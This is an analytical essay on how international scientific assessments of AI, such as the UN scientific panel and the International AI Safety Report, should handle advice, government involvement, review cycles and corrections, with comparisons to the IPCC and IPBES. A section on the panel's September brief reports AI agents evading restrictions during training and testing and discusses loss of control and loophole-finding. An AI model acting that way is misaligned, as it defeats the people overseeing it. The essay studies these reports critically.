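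### Advice in the UN Panel's preliminary report

Much of the preliminary report passes the test. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares four degrees of openness, from proprietary models to fully open development, by how much control outsiders get and how well the developer can prevent misuse. Governments that want independence from foreign suppliers can use this comparison, as can those that mainly fear misuse. The panel also writes that banning all generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health care. Here it identifies a drawback of a ban and leaves governments to decide whether to accept it.

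Some other sentences fail, or come close.

| Sentence | Problem | A version that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | It tells governments to legislate | Laws could give companies a stronger reason to develop safer systems, but there is little evidence on how well such laws work |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | It ranks governments' priorities for them | Rules that cover only content do not change how systems target people and amplify messages |
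| The Global Fund on AI "may help" | It names only one source of money | Countries could pool money through a global fund, a development bank or a regional coalition, each with its own costs |
| A UN-based platform for dialogue is "one promising option" | It gives no drawbacks | A UN platform would include every country, but the United States objects to a UN role in AI |

The sentence on legal incentives also fits badly with the panel's list of evidence gaps, where members write that evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice "remains thin". They may be right that laws are needed, but they have not shown it.

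The sentences about UN projects are milder but more awkward because of the panel's ties to the UN. The Secretary-General, who proposed the Global Fund, also recommended the panel's 40 members to the General Assembly, and UN staff support their work. Nothing suggests that anyone asked the panel to include its sentence about the Fund, but the panel cites no study to support it. On dialogue, the panel lists AI summits, standards bodies, an OECD partnership and an industry forum, and criticises each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It then proposes a UN platform without mentioning any weakness, and supporters of the OECD would not recognise their case in this account.

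These are a handful of sentences in about 45 pages, but a government that distrusts the UN could cite any one of them to argue that the panel is campaigning. The International AI Safety Report gives such critics less to quote. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

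Other people also turn findings into advice. When the preliminary report came out, Secretary-General Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Guterres holds a political office and was entitled to say so. The September brief is less clear-cut. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one member, Qinghua Lu, said "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The same day, UN News ran a story that Global Issues carried under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). In that headline, one member's opinion became a demand by the whole panel. Members can give advice under their own names elsewhere, but the panel should keep it out of its press releases.

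### Who chooses the questions?

An assessor could favour one policy through the choice of topics, even if every sentence passed the test. In *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2007) distinguished experts who argue for one policy from "honest brokers", who clarify or widen the range of choices. He especially criticised experts who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science.

But an honest broker still has to decide which options to include. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch (2015) argued in *Cartography of Pathways* that facts and values cannot be fully separated, because people often learn whether an aim is worth pursuing only when they see what achieving it would involve. A minister who wants a chatbot in every classroom might drop the idea after reading about the Turkish pupils who did worse once their chatbot was taken away. Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted assessors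 to map several policy pathways and their side effects, so that governments could revise their aims as well as their methods. In practice, they recommended something close to Pielke's approach, but they did not suggest that it makes assessors neutral.

Critics of the UN Panel have made both complaints. Salvaggio wrote that the panel's apparent attempt at neutrality in the preliminary report was itself political. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel had chosen the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident for its first brief and treated it as a problem of AI agents. In their view, this choice leads readers towards technical fixes and away from the company's legal liability for poor security.

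Tucker and colleagues are right that the choice of opening example matters. If the panel had begun with a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya, officials would have spent September discussing translation and hospital procurement. But the panel did address liability. Tucker and colleagues quote its passage calling civil liability an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of the costs. The passage then sets out the difficulties of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm, and it is a fair description of a policy option. The press release also gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident. Tucker and colleagues make their own policy argument when they write that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives sufficient grounds for action. The panel could not adopt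 that argument without breaking its mandate.

Choosing an assessment's questions always involves a value judgement, but its designers can decide who makes that judgement. At IPBES, governments make it when they examine the scoping document. The chair decides the scope of the International AI Safety Report, and the UN Panel's members choose the subjects of their briefs. However, the panel writes that it will take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

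Governments have already tried to influence the panel's agenda. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February, China's representative urged them to make capacity-building a "core issue", according to the UN. The panel's preliminary report, in July, gave a section to countries' capacity to influence how AI develops. Many developing countries wanted the same thing, so this does not prove that China had any influence. An open request like China's does little harm. The panel could invite governments to submit questions at each Global Dialogue, publish the list, and explain which ones it took up and why.

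### Acceptance, adoption and approval at IPBES

Governments at IPBES also have a say over the finished text. How much depends on the type of document.

| Procedure | What it means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and the Bureau confirm that the authors followed the procedures | All assessment and synthesis reports |
| Acceptance | The Plenary considers the text comprehensive and balanced, without discussing it section by section | Chapters and technical summaries |
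| Adoption | The Plenary endorses the text section by section | Synthesis reports, which combine several assessments |
| Approval | The Plenary agrees on every line | Summaries for policymakers |

The Plenary accepts, adopts and approves documents by consensus, so a single government can delay a sentence. For regional assessments, governments from the region review the documents first. Technical papers do not need government endorsement.

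The IPBES guide explains how delegates approve an assessment's summary. They normally discuss it in a contact group, a smaller meeting chaired by members of the Bureau, before it returns to the full Plenary. Observers may attend, but journalists may not. The assessment's co-chairs and coordinating lead authors sit on the podium, where they explain the evidence and say whether a proposed change is compatible with the chapters. For instance, if a delegate suggests replacing "is declining" with "may decline", an author can answer that twelve studies show a decline.

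Requiring the summary to be consistent with the chapters gives the authors a strong defence against false statements but much less protection against deletions. If a government has a true but embarrassing sentence removed, the summary will still be consistent with the chapters.

Once the Plenary has accepted the chapters, the only changes allowed are small editorial ones and those that keep the chapters consistent with the summary. The lead author has to identify the consistency changes in writing. Although this means editing the evidence to match its summary, the authors make the edits themselves, and readers can compare the result with earlier drafts on the IPBES website.

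### What governments removed in Berlin

One of the best-documented disputes over a summary comes from the IPCC, whose procedures IPBES adapted. In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on ways to reduce emissions. The authors' draft included graphs that grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising fastest in upper-middle-income countries, which include China. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Several developing countries feared that others would use the graphs to demand more from them, and the graphs were removed from the summary.

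Governments also shortened the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter it summarized, complained in an open letter that they approved it only after nearly three quarters of the text had been removed. He suggested that "summary *by* policymakers" would be a better name for the result. Sometimes one or two countries could get a sentence removed.

Governments in Berlin still approved a statement that emissions had grown faster between 2000 and 2010 than in the previous three decades, at 2.2% a year compared with 1.3%. Every government in the room had agreed to those figures, so none could easily dispute them later in the climate talks. The chapters, which governments also accepted, kept the information on income groups, so researchers could still find it. But a minister who read only the summary would have missed one of the most important facts about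 where emissions were growing.

Navroz Dubash and colleagues (2014) were less critical of the governments. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, they argued that any way of grouping countries has political implications, so the dispute was more than politics interfering with science. Grouping countries by current income, for example, draws attention away from what rich countries emitted in the past. Presenting several groupings from the start might have saved more of the material.

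Governments are likely to cut anything relevant to ongoing negotiations. In an AI summary, this could include the UN Panel's figures showing that 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. Both countries use access to chips as a bargaining tool, and either could have blocked the figures' inclusion under IPBES rules.

Independence does not remove all diplomatic caution, however. No government had to approve the passage on elections by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but it reads like government-approved text. The panel describes a fake recording of "a sitting Head of State" that urged voters to stay away from a primary election. It names neither the president nor the country, although the case, which involved Joe Biden's voice in New Hampshire, was famous. It mentions Romania, where a court annulled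 a presidential election, only in a footnote.

### Does it help if governments ask?

The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 is usually cited as evidence that governments ignore assessments they did not request. The United Nations Environment Programme presented it in Jakarta that November, while governments that had joined the biodiversity treaty were meeting there. These governments had their own scientific advisory body under the treaty and no procedure for endorsing the assessment, so it had no formal place in their decisions. The scientists had also published a short summary for policymakers, so the assessment's length does not fully explain why governments ignored it. Robert Watson, who chaired the project, later chaired both the IPCC and IPBES, where governments commission the reports.

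The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment gave governments a smaller role than IPBES does, but it still had some influence. It popularised the term "ecosystem services". In Britain, a parliamentary committee examined its findings, and the government later helped pay for a national ecosystem assessment, published in 2011. An early evaluation for the United Nations Environment Programme found little evidence of direct effects on policy, particularly in developing countries. The project seems to have influenced how officials described nature sooner than it influenced their actions.

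The pollinator assessment is the clearest case of influence at IPBES. In December 2016, ten months after the Plenary accepted it, the governments that are party to the biodiversity treaty endorsed its key messages. At the same meeting, the Netherlands and about a dozen other countries formed a coalition to protect pollinators and cited the assessment as their reason. The members promised national strategies, which some have since written. This is good evidence that the assessment prompted governments to act. Finding out whether bee numbers rose as a result would require a comparison with similar countries outside the coalition.

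The influence of the 2019 global assessment is harder to judge. Governments cited it in the Kunming-Montreal biodiversity framework, which they adopted in December 2022, as evidence that nature is deteriorating at an unprecedented rate. But the framework's best-known target, to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030, came from a campaign by scientists, conservation groups and governments, and IPBES had not recommended that figure. The assessment probably made the problem harder to deny but had less effect on the choice of remedy, as one would expect given that IPBES may not prescribe policy.

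Government approval of an assessment's summaries evidently does not guarantee that policymakers will use its findings. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, report that a 2019 review of IPBES found it needed to do more to engage important stakeholders and feed its findings into policy. Governments had by then been approving its summaries for three years.

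Three biodiversity assessments are too few to show what makes an assessment influential, particularly since public concern about nature also grew between 1995 and 2019. Still, the evidence is stronger for letting governments request an assessment than for letting them edit it. Governments neither requested nor edited the Global Biodiversity Assessment, and it had little influence. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had some influence without line-by-line approval by governments. Both AI bodies began with a request from governments, so they have already avoided the main mistake of the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

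### How far should governments be involved in AI assessments?

The AI bodies give governments much less power over the text than IPBES and the IPCC do. The closest older model is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), whose scientists have assessed radiation since the 1950s.

| Body | Who sets the questions | Governments' role in drafts | Government approval |
|---|---|---|---|
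| IPCC and IPBES | Governments, with advice from scientists | They review drafts | Yes, line by line for the summary |
| UNSCEAR | Governments commission reports | They supply data and review drafts | No |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, within a subject set by governments | Their nominees comment | No |
| UN Panel | The members, within a mandate set by the General Assembly | No formal role | No |

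This was a deliberate choice at the UN. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance and to have more say in nominating experts, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side, but he warns that too much government involvement can damage scientists' credibility and that too little can make their findings irrelevant to officials.

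The case for independence from governments is stronger in AI than in biodiversity. Few countries gain much strategically from hiding a decline in wild bees, but the United States and China are competing over AI, and a consensus rule would give each of them a veto. Government approval also takes time, which matters more when the evidence changes every few months.

The case for government involvement is strongest for countries that do not build advanced AI. They depend on systems they cannot inspect, and the panel is one of their few independent sources of evidence. If they cannot influence its questions, its reports may cover Californian laboratories in detail but include very little about the software in their own hospitals. Officials who help to shape a report also learn what is in it, and Pouget and colleagues consider this process politically valuable in itself.

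Pouget and colleagues proposed two assessments to meet these conflicting needs, drawing on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held with an Oxford research group in July 2024. In the first, the UN would run a process like the IPCC's, with governments and scientists working together over several years on a broad range of risks and benefits. In the second, independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions for that report but would have no control over the text.

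They argued that the more governments a process includes, the slower it becomes, and that an assessment with something for everyone tends to lose depth. The UN could provide political support and the independent scientists could provide technical detail. The two bodies would share some experts and attend each other's meetings, but neither would have to wait for the other. For the independent report, they considered three hosts:

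- The network of national AI safety institutes had close contact with the technology, but its members were a small group of mostly wealthy countries.
- The OECD had long experience of yearly reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal.
- The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was freer from governments but had less secure funding.

Governments have built only the independent half of this design. The International AI Safety Report resembles the proposed independent report, although it still has no permanent international host. The UN also created a panel of independent scientists instead of a process in which governments negotiate, so there are now two independent assessments of AI but none that governments have agreed to. The UN panel is close to the UNSCEAR model, which Pouget and colleagues thought would work less well for AI because radiation science is more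 stable and UNSCEAR avoids questions of economic benefit.

Pouget and colleagues warned that a scientist-led UN process might cover advanced AI in too little depth and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every country. The July report's single paragraph on loss of control supports the first part of the warning, although the September brief went much deeper. The second part looks too pessimistic so far. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first Global Dialogue, where the panel presented its findings, as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states.

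The UN could involve governments more without giving them a vote on the panel's text. Besides submitting questions, governments could comment on a draft, and the panel could publish the comments with its replies, as IPBES does. The General Assembly could then pass a resolution listing the findings it accepts, much as it acknowledges UNSCEAR's reports. Governments would have to commit themselves publicly, and if they left out an inconvenient finding, readers could still see it in the panel's report.

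### The case against any "IPCC for AI"

Some critics opposed creating any such body. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, made this case soon after the Bletchley summit in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It cited criticisms that the IPCC exaggerates risks and plays down uncertainty, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with ideological allies. It also feared that an international panel might one day have to approve AI models before companies could sell them.

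Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite charge, that the IPCC's predictions were too optimistic because governments wanted a compromise. Each charge could be true of some findings, and the record on sea level and surface warming contains errors in both directions. This is a reason to check particular findings, but a weak reason to have no assessment. Without one, officials would still hear about AI risks from companies, campaigners and think tanks, few of which publish their reviewers' comments.

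The charge that governments stack author teams hardly applies to the AI bodies, because governments do not choose the writers of the International AI Safety Report and could not change individual names on the list for the UN Panel. These arrangements make stacking difficult, but they also deny governments the involvement that many developing countries wanted.

Groupthink is a more serious concern. The same person chairs one AI body and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel does not publish its members' disagreements. Publishing individual estimates and named dissents would address this concern better than any assurance of independence.

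Neither body has the power to approve models, and the UN Panel's mandate forbids it even to recommend an approval system. CEI is right, however, that an assessment can help people who want more regulation. Guterres's "do not wait" showed how quickly this can happen. The same evidence can also help their opponents, who could quote the panel's statement that there is little proof that existing governance instruments work. The panel can defend that statement more easily if it has not already told governments which laws they need.

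### Assessment without the United States

The United States has withdrawn its support from all of these bodies, including those that gave it a say over every line. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American departments to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including IPBES and the IPCC. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), calls membership "contrary to the interests of the United States". It also covers United Nations University, whose staff later helped the UN Panel with its drafting.

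Four weeks later, the second International AI Safety Report came out without American backing, although the United States had supported the first. Then on 12 February, the United States voted against the UN Panel's members. Its representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

The American position on the panel had hardened since the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. The United States could have asked for a vote then. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the country cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The panel published nothing between August and February, so its findings cannot explain the change.

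The United States had the right to approve the text at IPBES and the IPCC and left both, so the same right would probably not have won American support for the panel. It may have helped keep earlier American governments involved, since the United States was a founding member of IPBES and stayed for more than 13 years. But one government's participation can end with an election, which makes it a weak reason to grant a permanent veto.

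The assessments can continue without the United States. In Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies*, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said the panel would continue with its agreed reports and keep making decisions by consensus. Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, said individual American scientists could still contribute but their country would no longer help guide the work. The withdrawal will also hurt IPBES. In a statement published in Maine Environmental News' *United States' Announced Intention to Withdraw from Participation in IPBES* (2026), IPBES described American scientists, policymakers and communities as some of its most engaged contributors.

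The absence of the United States matters more for AI than for biodiversity. A biodiversity assessment can still be useful to Brazil or Indonesia if the US government ignores it, because those governments control their own forests. They have much less control over American AI companies. They can set conditions for selling AI systems in their own markets, but they cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or order it to hand over its monitoring logs. Most governments can therefore see the UN Panel as legitimate while it still lacks the cooperation of the US government, which could do the most with its findings.

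The panel cannot change American policy, but it can make it easier for a later American government to return. It could consult more American scientists and ask the companies that reviewed the International AI Safety Report to comment on its drafts. Above all, it should remove the sentences that promote UN projects, because they support the American charge that the UN is using the panel to extend its role.

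## How often to assess, and how to update and correct

An assessment starts to go out of date before it is published. The age of its evidence depends partly on the *cycle*, the time between editions, and partly on the *evidence cut-off*, the last day on which authors may add a new study. After the cut-off, they still have to edit and translate the text and sometimes seek approval for it. Just before a new edition comes out, the newest evidence in the current one is as old as the cycle plus this delay.

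For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC stopped accepting new papers at the end of January and published in August. Six months makes little difference to most climate science. For the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the cutoff was 5 December 2024, only eight weeks before publication. Two weeks after the cutoff, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones on difficult tests of programming and reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it at the front of the report.

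The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its July report as the best available evidence "at the time of publication", but the members must have stopped collecting evidence before then. They cite a news story from as late as 1 June, but their chart of benchmark scores has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. If the report gave a cut-off date, which would take one line, readers would know which evidence came too late for the members to consider.

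### How long the cycles are

Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives assessment cycles of six to seven years for the IPCC and three years for IPBES. But the IPBES figure is how long an assessment takes to produce, and the wait for a new one on the same subject is much longer. Governments accepted the pollinator assessment in February 2016, and IPBES has not yet replaced it.

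| Body | Time to make an assessment | Time until the next on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | About four years | Never repeated |
| IPBES | About three years | Nine years for the global assessment (2019, next due in 2028) |
| IPCC | Six to seven years for a full round | Six to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year | About a year |
| UN Panel | Less than four months for the preliminary report | About ten months (July 2026 to May 2027) |

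Repeating an assessment helps most when assessors ask the same question again. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment reported on degraded ecosystem services in 2005, and IPBES reported on nature's contributions to people in 2019. Because the categories had changed, nobody can tell from the two findings whether conditions got worse. AI assessors should keep a short list of questions that they answer in the same form every year, even if they reorganise everything else.

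### The arithmetic of a doubling time

According to the METR study that the UN Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t/d* in *t* months.

| Time since the cut-off | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
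| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

If agents can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, a year later they would manage tasks that take three to eight hours. After three years, the range would be 35 to 512 hours, or roughly one to thirteen working weeks.

If a yearly report had a two-month delay, its readers would be using evidence up to 14 months old. As the 14-month row shows, that evidence would understate the measure by a factor of 4 to 11, which is bad but much better than under a three-year cycle. The columns also move further apart over time, with the faster estimate about two and a half times the slower one after one year and almost fifteen times after three. An assessor who publishes every three years would therefore have to write for a very uncertain future even if the trend holds, which it may not.

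Growth of 35 or 500 times in this measure does not imply equal growth in risk. The measure covers only software tasks, and harm also depends on factors such as who can use the agents, what safeguards they meet and how fast defenders improve with the same tools. Risk also tends to change in steps. If a certain kind of fraud takes eight hours of skilled work, agents that improve from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks can still do only part of it. Going from four hours to eight could make the fraud easy to automate, and going from eight to 500 would add little to that particular crime. The measure could therefore grow fourfold with no change in a given danger, and the danger could then change a lot over the next doubling.

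### Three figures and their later values

The practical question is how quickly published figures go stale. Three from the AI assessments have later counterparts.

| Subject | As published | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 88% (UN Panel, July 2026) | 94% by September |
| People using AI every week | At least 700 million (International AI Safety Report, February 2026) | Over a billion (UN Panel, July) |
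| Software tasks that agents can do | About half an hour of a programmer's work (International AI Safety Report, February 2026) | Often a day or more (late 2026) |

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 88% to 94%, which halved the share of problems that the best model got wrong. This change hardly matters to a reader of the July report, because the members wanted to show that AI had become very good at mathematics very fast, and a higher score strengthens that point. The next edition will need a harder test, since a score of 94% leaves little room to tell one excellent model from another.

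The weekly user figures may not measure the same thing, because one team referred to "leading AI systems" and the other to "conversational AI". Still, they show that a number in a yearly report can look low within five months.

Only the third change could mislead an official. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some half-hour coding tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length had therefore more than tripled in a year, which fits the slower column of the doubling table. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", so the jump from half an hour to a day exaggerates the progress. But a minister who planned in February for software that needs checking every half hour would now have the wrong plan. This is the only one of the three figures that needed an update before the next edition.

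### What speed costs

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who have other jobs, wrote their preliminary report in about three months. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, which is over four online meetings a week. The effort is impressive, and its effects are visible in the text.

The most serious slip is in a passage on schools. The members report gains from AI tools that were "human-centred and pedagogically driven", but they cite a 2017 study of the One Laptop per Child programme. That study examined the effects of giving ordinary laptops to primary schools in Peru and found no clear improvement in mathematics or language scores. It does not support the claim about AI tools, though the claim may well be true, since the Turkish pupils who got guided hints did much better during practice than the others.

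Other errors are smaller. Two references on mental health software seem to be swapped. The members cite an association of psychiatrists for approvals by the American drug regulator, and they cite the regulator for how many psychologists use the products. A passage on measuring AI capabilities refers readers to a section about market concentration. None of this changes a main finding, but a reviewer checking the reference list could have found the laptop study in a few minutes.

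The members describe no outside review of the draft. They call the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which puts the consultation after publication. Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, nevertheless said in a United Nations statement that the realities in the report were "now on the record, independently verified". Gill may have meant that the authors are independent of companies and governments, which is mostly true, but verification requires someone other than the authors to check the work.

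The deadline also left delegates little time to read the report. It came out on a Wednesday and the Global Dialogue opened the following Monday, with two full working days in between. IPBES sends governments its final drafts early enough for them to comment in writing at least two weeks before the Plenary meets.

### Who checked the drafts?

Under the IPBES procedures, the two rounds of outside review for a standard assessment take at least 14 weeks in total, not counting the time authors need to answer the comments. The UN Panel had only 17 weeks between its first meeting and publication, so it could not have used this procedure.

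The fast-track procedure combines the two rounds. Experts and governments review the first draft together, for as little as six weeks, and governments then see the final version. Authors also skip the detailed scoping. The Plenary may ask for a more robust review if the subject is complex. The pollinator assessment still took 26 months on the fast track, because most of the work in an assessment is reading, writing and answering comments.

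Bengio and colleagues had far more outside help than the UN Panel. Besides the Expert Advisory Panel and the senior advisers, they list 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and some 70 individuals who reviewed the text informally. A report can therefore appear every year and still have many outside reviewers.

The review process falls short of IPBES's in two ways. First, IPBES wants reviewers who took no part in preparing the chapters they review, but at least five of the reviewing organisations, among them SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, each employed one of the writers. The individuals who read the draft at SaferAI may have had no part in writing it, but they were still commenting on a colleague's work. Second, no review editor checked whether the writers had dealt properly with the comments.

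The UN Panel could use the fast track's six-week joint review for its 2027 report. This single round would provide most of the benefit of two, because a second round is mainly for checking whether authors have fixed the problems reviewers found in the first, and a review editor can do that faster.

### The Key Updates of late 2025

Bengio said at the time that a single yearly publication could not keep pace with AI, so his team began publishing Key Updates, each on one subject.

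Short updates on a single topic are a good idea. An update on safeguards, for example, needs a handful of reviewers from one field, and officials with no interest in safeguards can ignore it. The updates to the January 2025 edition were less well timed. The first came almost nine months after that edition, the second six weeks later, and a new edition ten weeks after that. If the point is to keep the evidence current, an update is most useful about halfway between editions.

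The February 2026 edition opens with a useful list of developments since the previous one, such as more evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks. But the list leaves out changes in the writers' judgement. For example, the previous edition reported a broad consensus that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed to cause loss of control, while the new one reports early signs of those capabilities. The list doesn't mention this shift, so an official can discover it only by comparing the two editions.

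### The September brief

The UN Panel's brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face appeared about two months after the events. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page, the agents got round restrictions during training and testing between May and July, and no human directed the individual steps. The members relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. They concluded that, in general, more capable systems with the wrong goals can be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. They also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

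The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) separates observation from projection. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It first sets out what the summer's incident shows, then examines how the same mechanisms could cause worse trouble in more capable agents. This is the right order, and it lets a reader accept the account of the incident while still doubting the forecast.

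The members had explained that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues reply that this disclaimer does not cover statements about motives. They quote a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group, and another that compares the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people.

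Tucker and colleagues are right about "willingly". We can observe that an agent wrote a certain message, but we have to infer why. The panel itself had warned in July that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it faithfully reflects what the model is doing. But Tucker and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they say that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. That is also an inference, and researchers disagree about it. The brief needed a category between observation and projection for interpretations of what happened, with competing ones presented side by side.

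An outside reviewer would probably have asked for that. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", a standard UN label for a text that has not been through the organisation's editors. The press release also shows haste, with nearly the same sentence appearing twice in one member's quotation. Readers cannot tell from the brief's label how carefully the science was checked. Before the first brief, Oweke wrote that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. If so, the panel should say on the cover who checked the text.

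IPBES already requires this of its lesser products. A technical paper must state prominently that experts and governments have reviewed it but the Plenary has not accepted it. Supporting material must carry a notice that it has not been formally reviewed, and workshop proceedings must disclose whether they were reviewed before publication and by whom. In July 2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, IPBES held a five-day online workshop where 22 experts discussed how the loss of nature affects the risk of pandemics. The report came out that October with a notice informing readers that the Plenary had not endorsed it. IPBES is known for being slow, but it produced this report nearly as fast as the UN Panel produced its brief.

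### Correcting errors

A figure can be wrong from the start, or it can be right and become outdated. Authors can also change their minds about what the same evidence means. Readers need to know which has happened, because an error, unlike an outdated figure, reflects on the authors.

In a well-known error, the IPCC stated in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report, and reviewers had questioned it before publication. The IPCC acknowledged the mistake only in January 2010, after weeks of bad press, and adopted a formal procedure for handling errors the following year.

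IPBES had such a procedure from early on. A reader who finds a possible mistake tells the secretariat, which asks the co-chairs of the assessment to investigate. If the assessment's co-chairs confirm the mistake, the co-chairs of the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel decide what to do. They can post a provisional correction on the website, with an evaluation of how much the error affects the report and its summary. The Plenary then ratifies the correction at its next session. If the co-chairs reject the complaint, they must give their reasons in writing to the reader and to the Plenary. The IPBES guide applies a similar process to complaints about plagiarism, falsified data and authorship.

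The written answer is the best part of the process, because it makes an objection hard to ignore. The weak part is that the co-chairs investigate their own report, when a review editor who did not write the text would be a better judge. Having governments ratify corrections also makes little sense for AI, because a figure could be out of date before they approve its correction.

The procedure covers only mistakes. Apart from a new assessment, IPBES has no comparable way to tell readers that a finding that was correct in 2016 no longer holds. The UN Panel, by contrast, promises to post updated versions of its brief at the same link, with the earlier ones listed below, but readers would still have to compare two long documents to find out what had changed.

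### Evaluating the whole organisation

The Plenary commissioned an outside review at the end of IPBES's first work programme, because correcting errors in the text of an assessment does not show whether the assessment is useful. An independent panel, coordinated by the International Science Council, reported in 2019. It criticised how IPBES engaged stakeholders and fed its findings into policy, and thought that the assessments had crowded out the platform's other work, such as support for policymakers.

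At its session that spring, the Plenary adopted a new work programme that runs until 2030. Governments can add requests for assessments in stages instead of settling everything at the start. The programme's explicit objectives include policy support, communication and regular review of the platform's own effectiveness. The last of these is the clearest gain, because IPBES now has to expect another review. Officials had begun to draft the programme before the reviewers finished, so not all of these changes resulted from the review. Adopting the objectives also does not ensure that IPBES will meet them.

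The UN Panel's members serve until February 2029, so an outside review would be most useful by the middle of 2028, before the Secretary-General looks for members for the next three-year term. The reviewers should not come from the UN office that runs the secretariat. They could take thirty findings from the panel's reports and check how many still held up a year later, and whether the members had expressed doubt about the ones that did not. They could also ask officials in countries such as Kenya and Uruguay to name one decision in which the panel's work made a difference.

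### A schedule in layers

One publication cannot be both thoroughly reviewed and up to date. The AI bodies are already moving towards publishing several products at different speeds, but they don't say what standard each one meets. A clearer schedule might look like this.

| Layer | Timing | Outside review | What the cover states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base report | Yearly | Six weeks, by experts and governments together, with comments and replies published | The cut-off date and the number of reviewers |
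| Dated update | Every four months, for the chapters that need it | Two weeks, by three or four specialists | Which findings it replaces |
| Rapid brief | Within weeks of an important event | Two named readers from outside the panel | That it has not had full review, and when it expires |
| Log of changes | Continuous | Anyone may report a problem, and a review editor decides | The date and the reason for each change |

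METR's measure doubles every four months on the faster trend, so with updates every four months it would at most double between them. Subjects that change slowly should be updated rarely. For example, which languages AI handles badly will change less in four months than what agents can do. A six-point rise in a benchmark score doesn't justify a new chapter either. A sensible rule is to update when a finding's confidence label would change, or when an official who relied on the old text would now decide differently.

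A rapid brief should expire after a year unless the members add its findings to the base report. Otherwise, a lightly checked brief about one incident could become the panel's most quoted text on loss of control.

For the base report, the members can work backwards from the Global Dialogue in May 2027. They could send a draft to reviewers in mid-January, close the review at the end of February, revise until the end of March and publish in mid-April. Delegates would have at least two weeks to read it. The members would mark anything they added after the review, so that readers could see which passages no outsider had checked.

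The log is the cheapest layer and probably the most useful. Its first entries could be these.

| Finding | Change | Reason | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best score on FrontierMath is 88% (UN Panel) | 94% by September 2026 | New data | None, but the next report needs a harder test |
| Pupils gain from well-designed AI tools (UN Panel) | The cited study is about laptops; replace it | Error | Depends on whether better studies support the claim |
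| AI systems lack the capabilities for loss of control (International AI Safety Report, 2025) | Early signs of them, not yet at the level needed (2026) | Changed judgement | Substantial |

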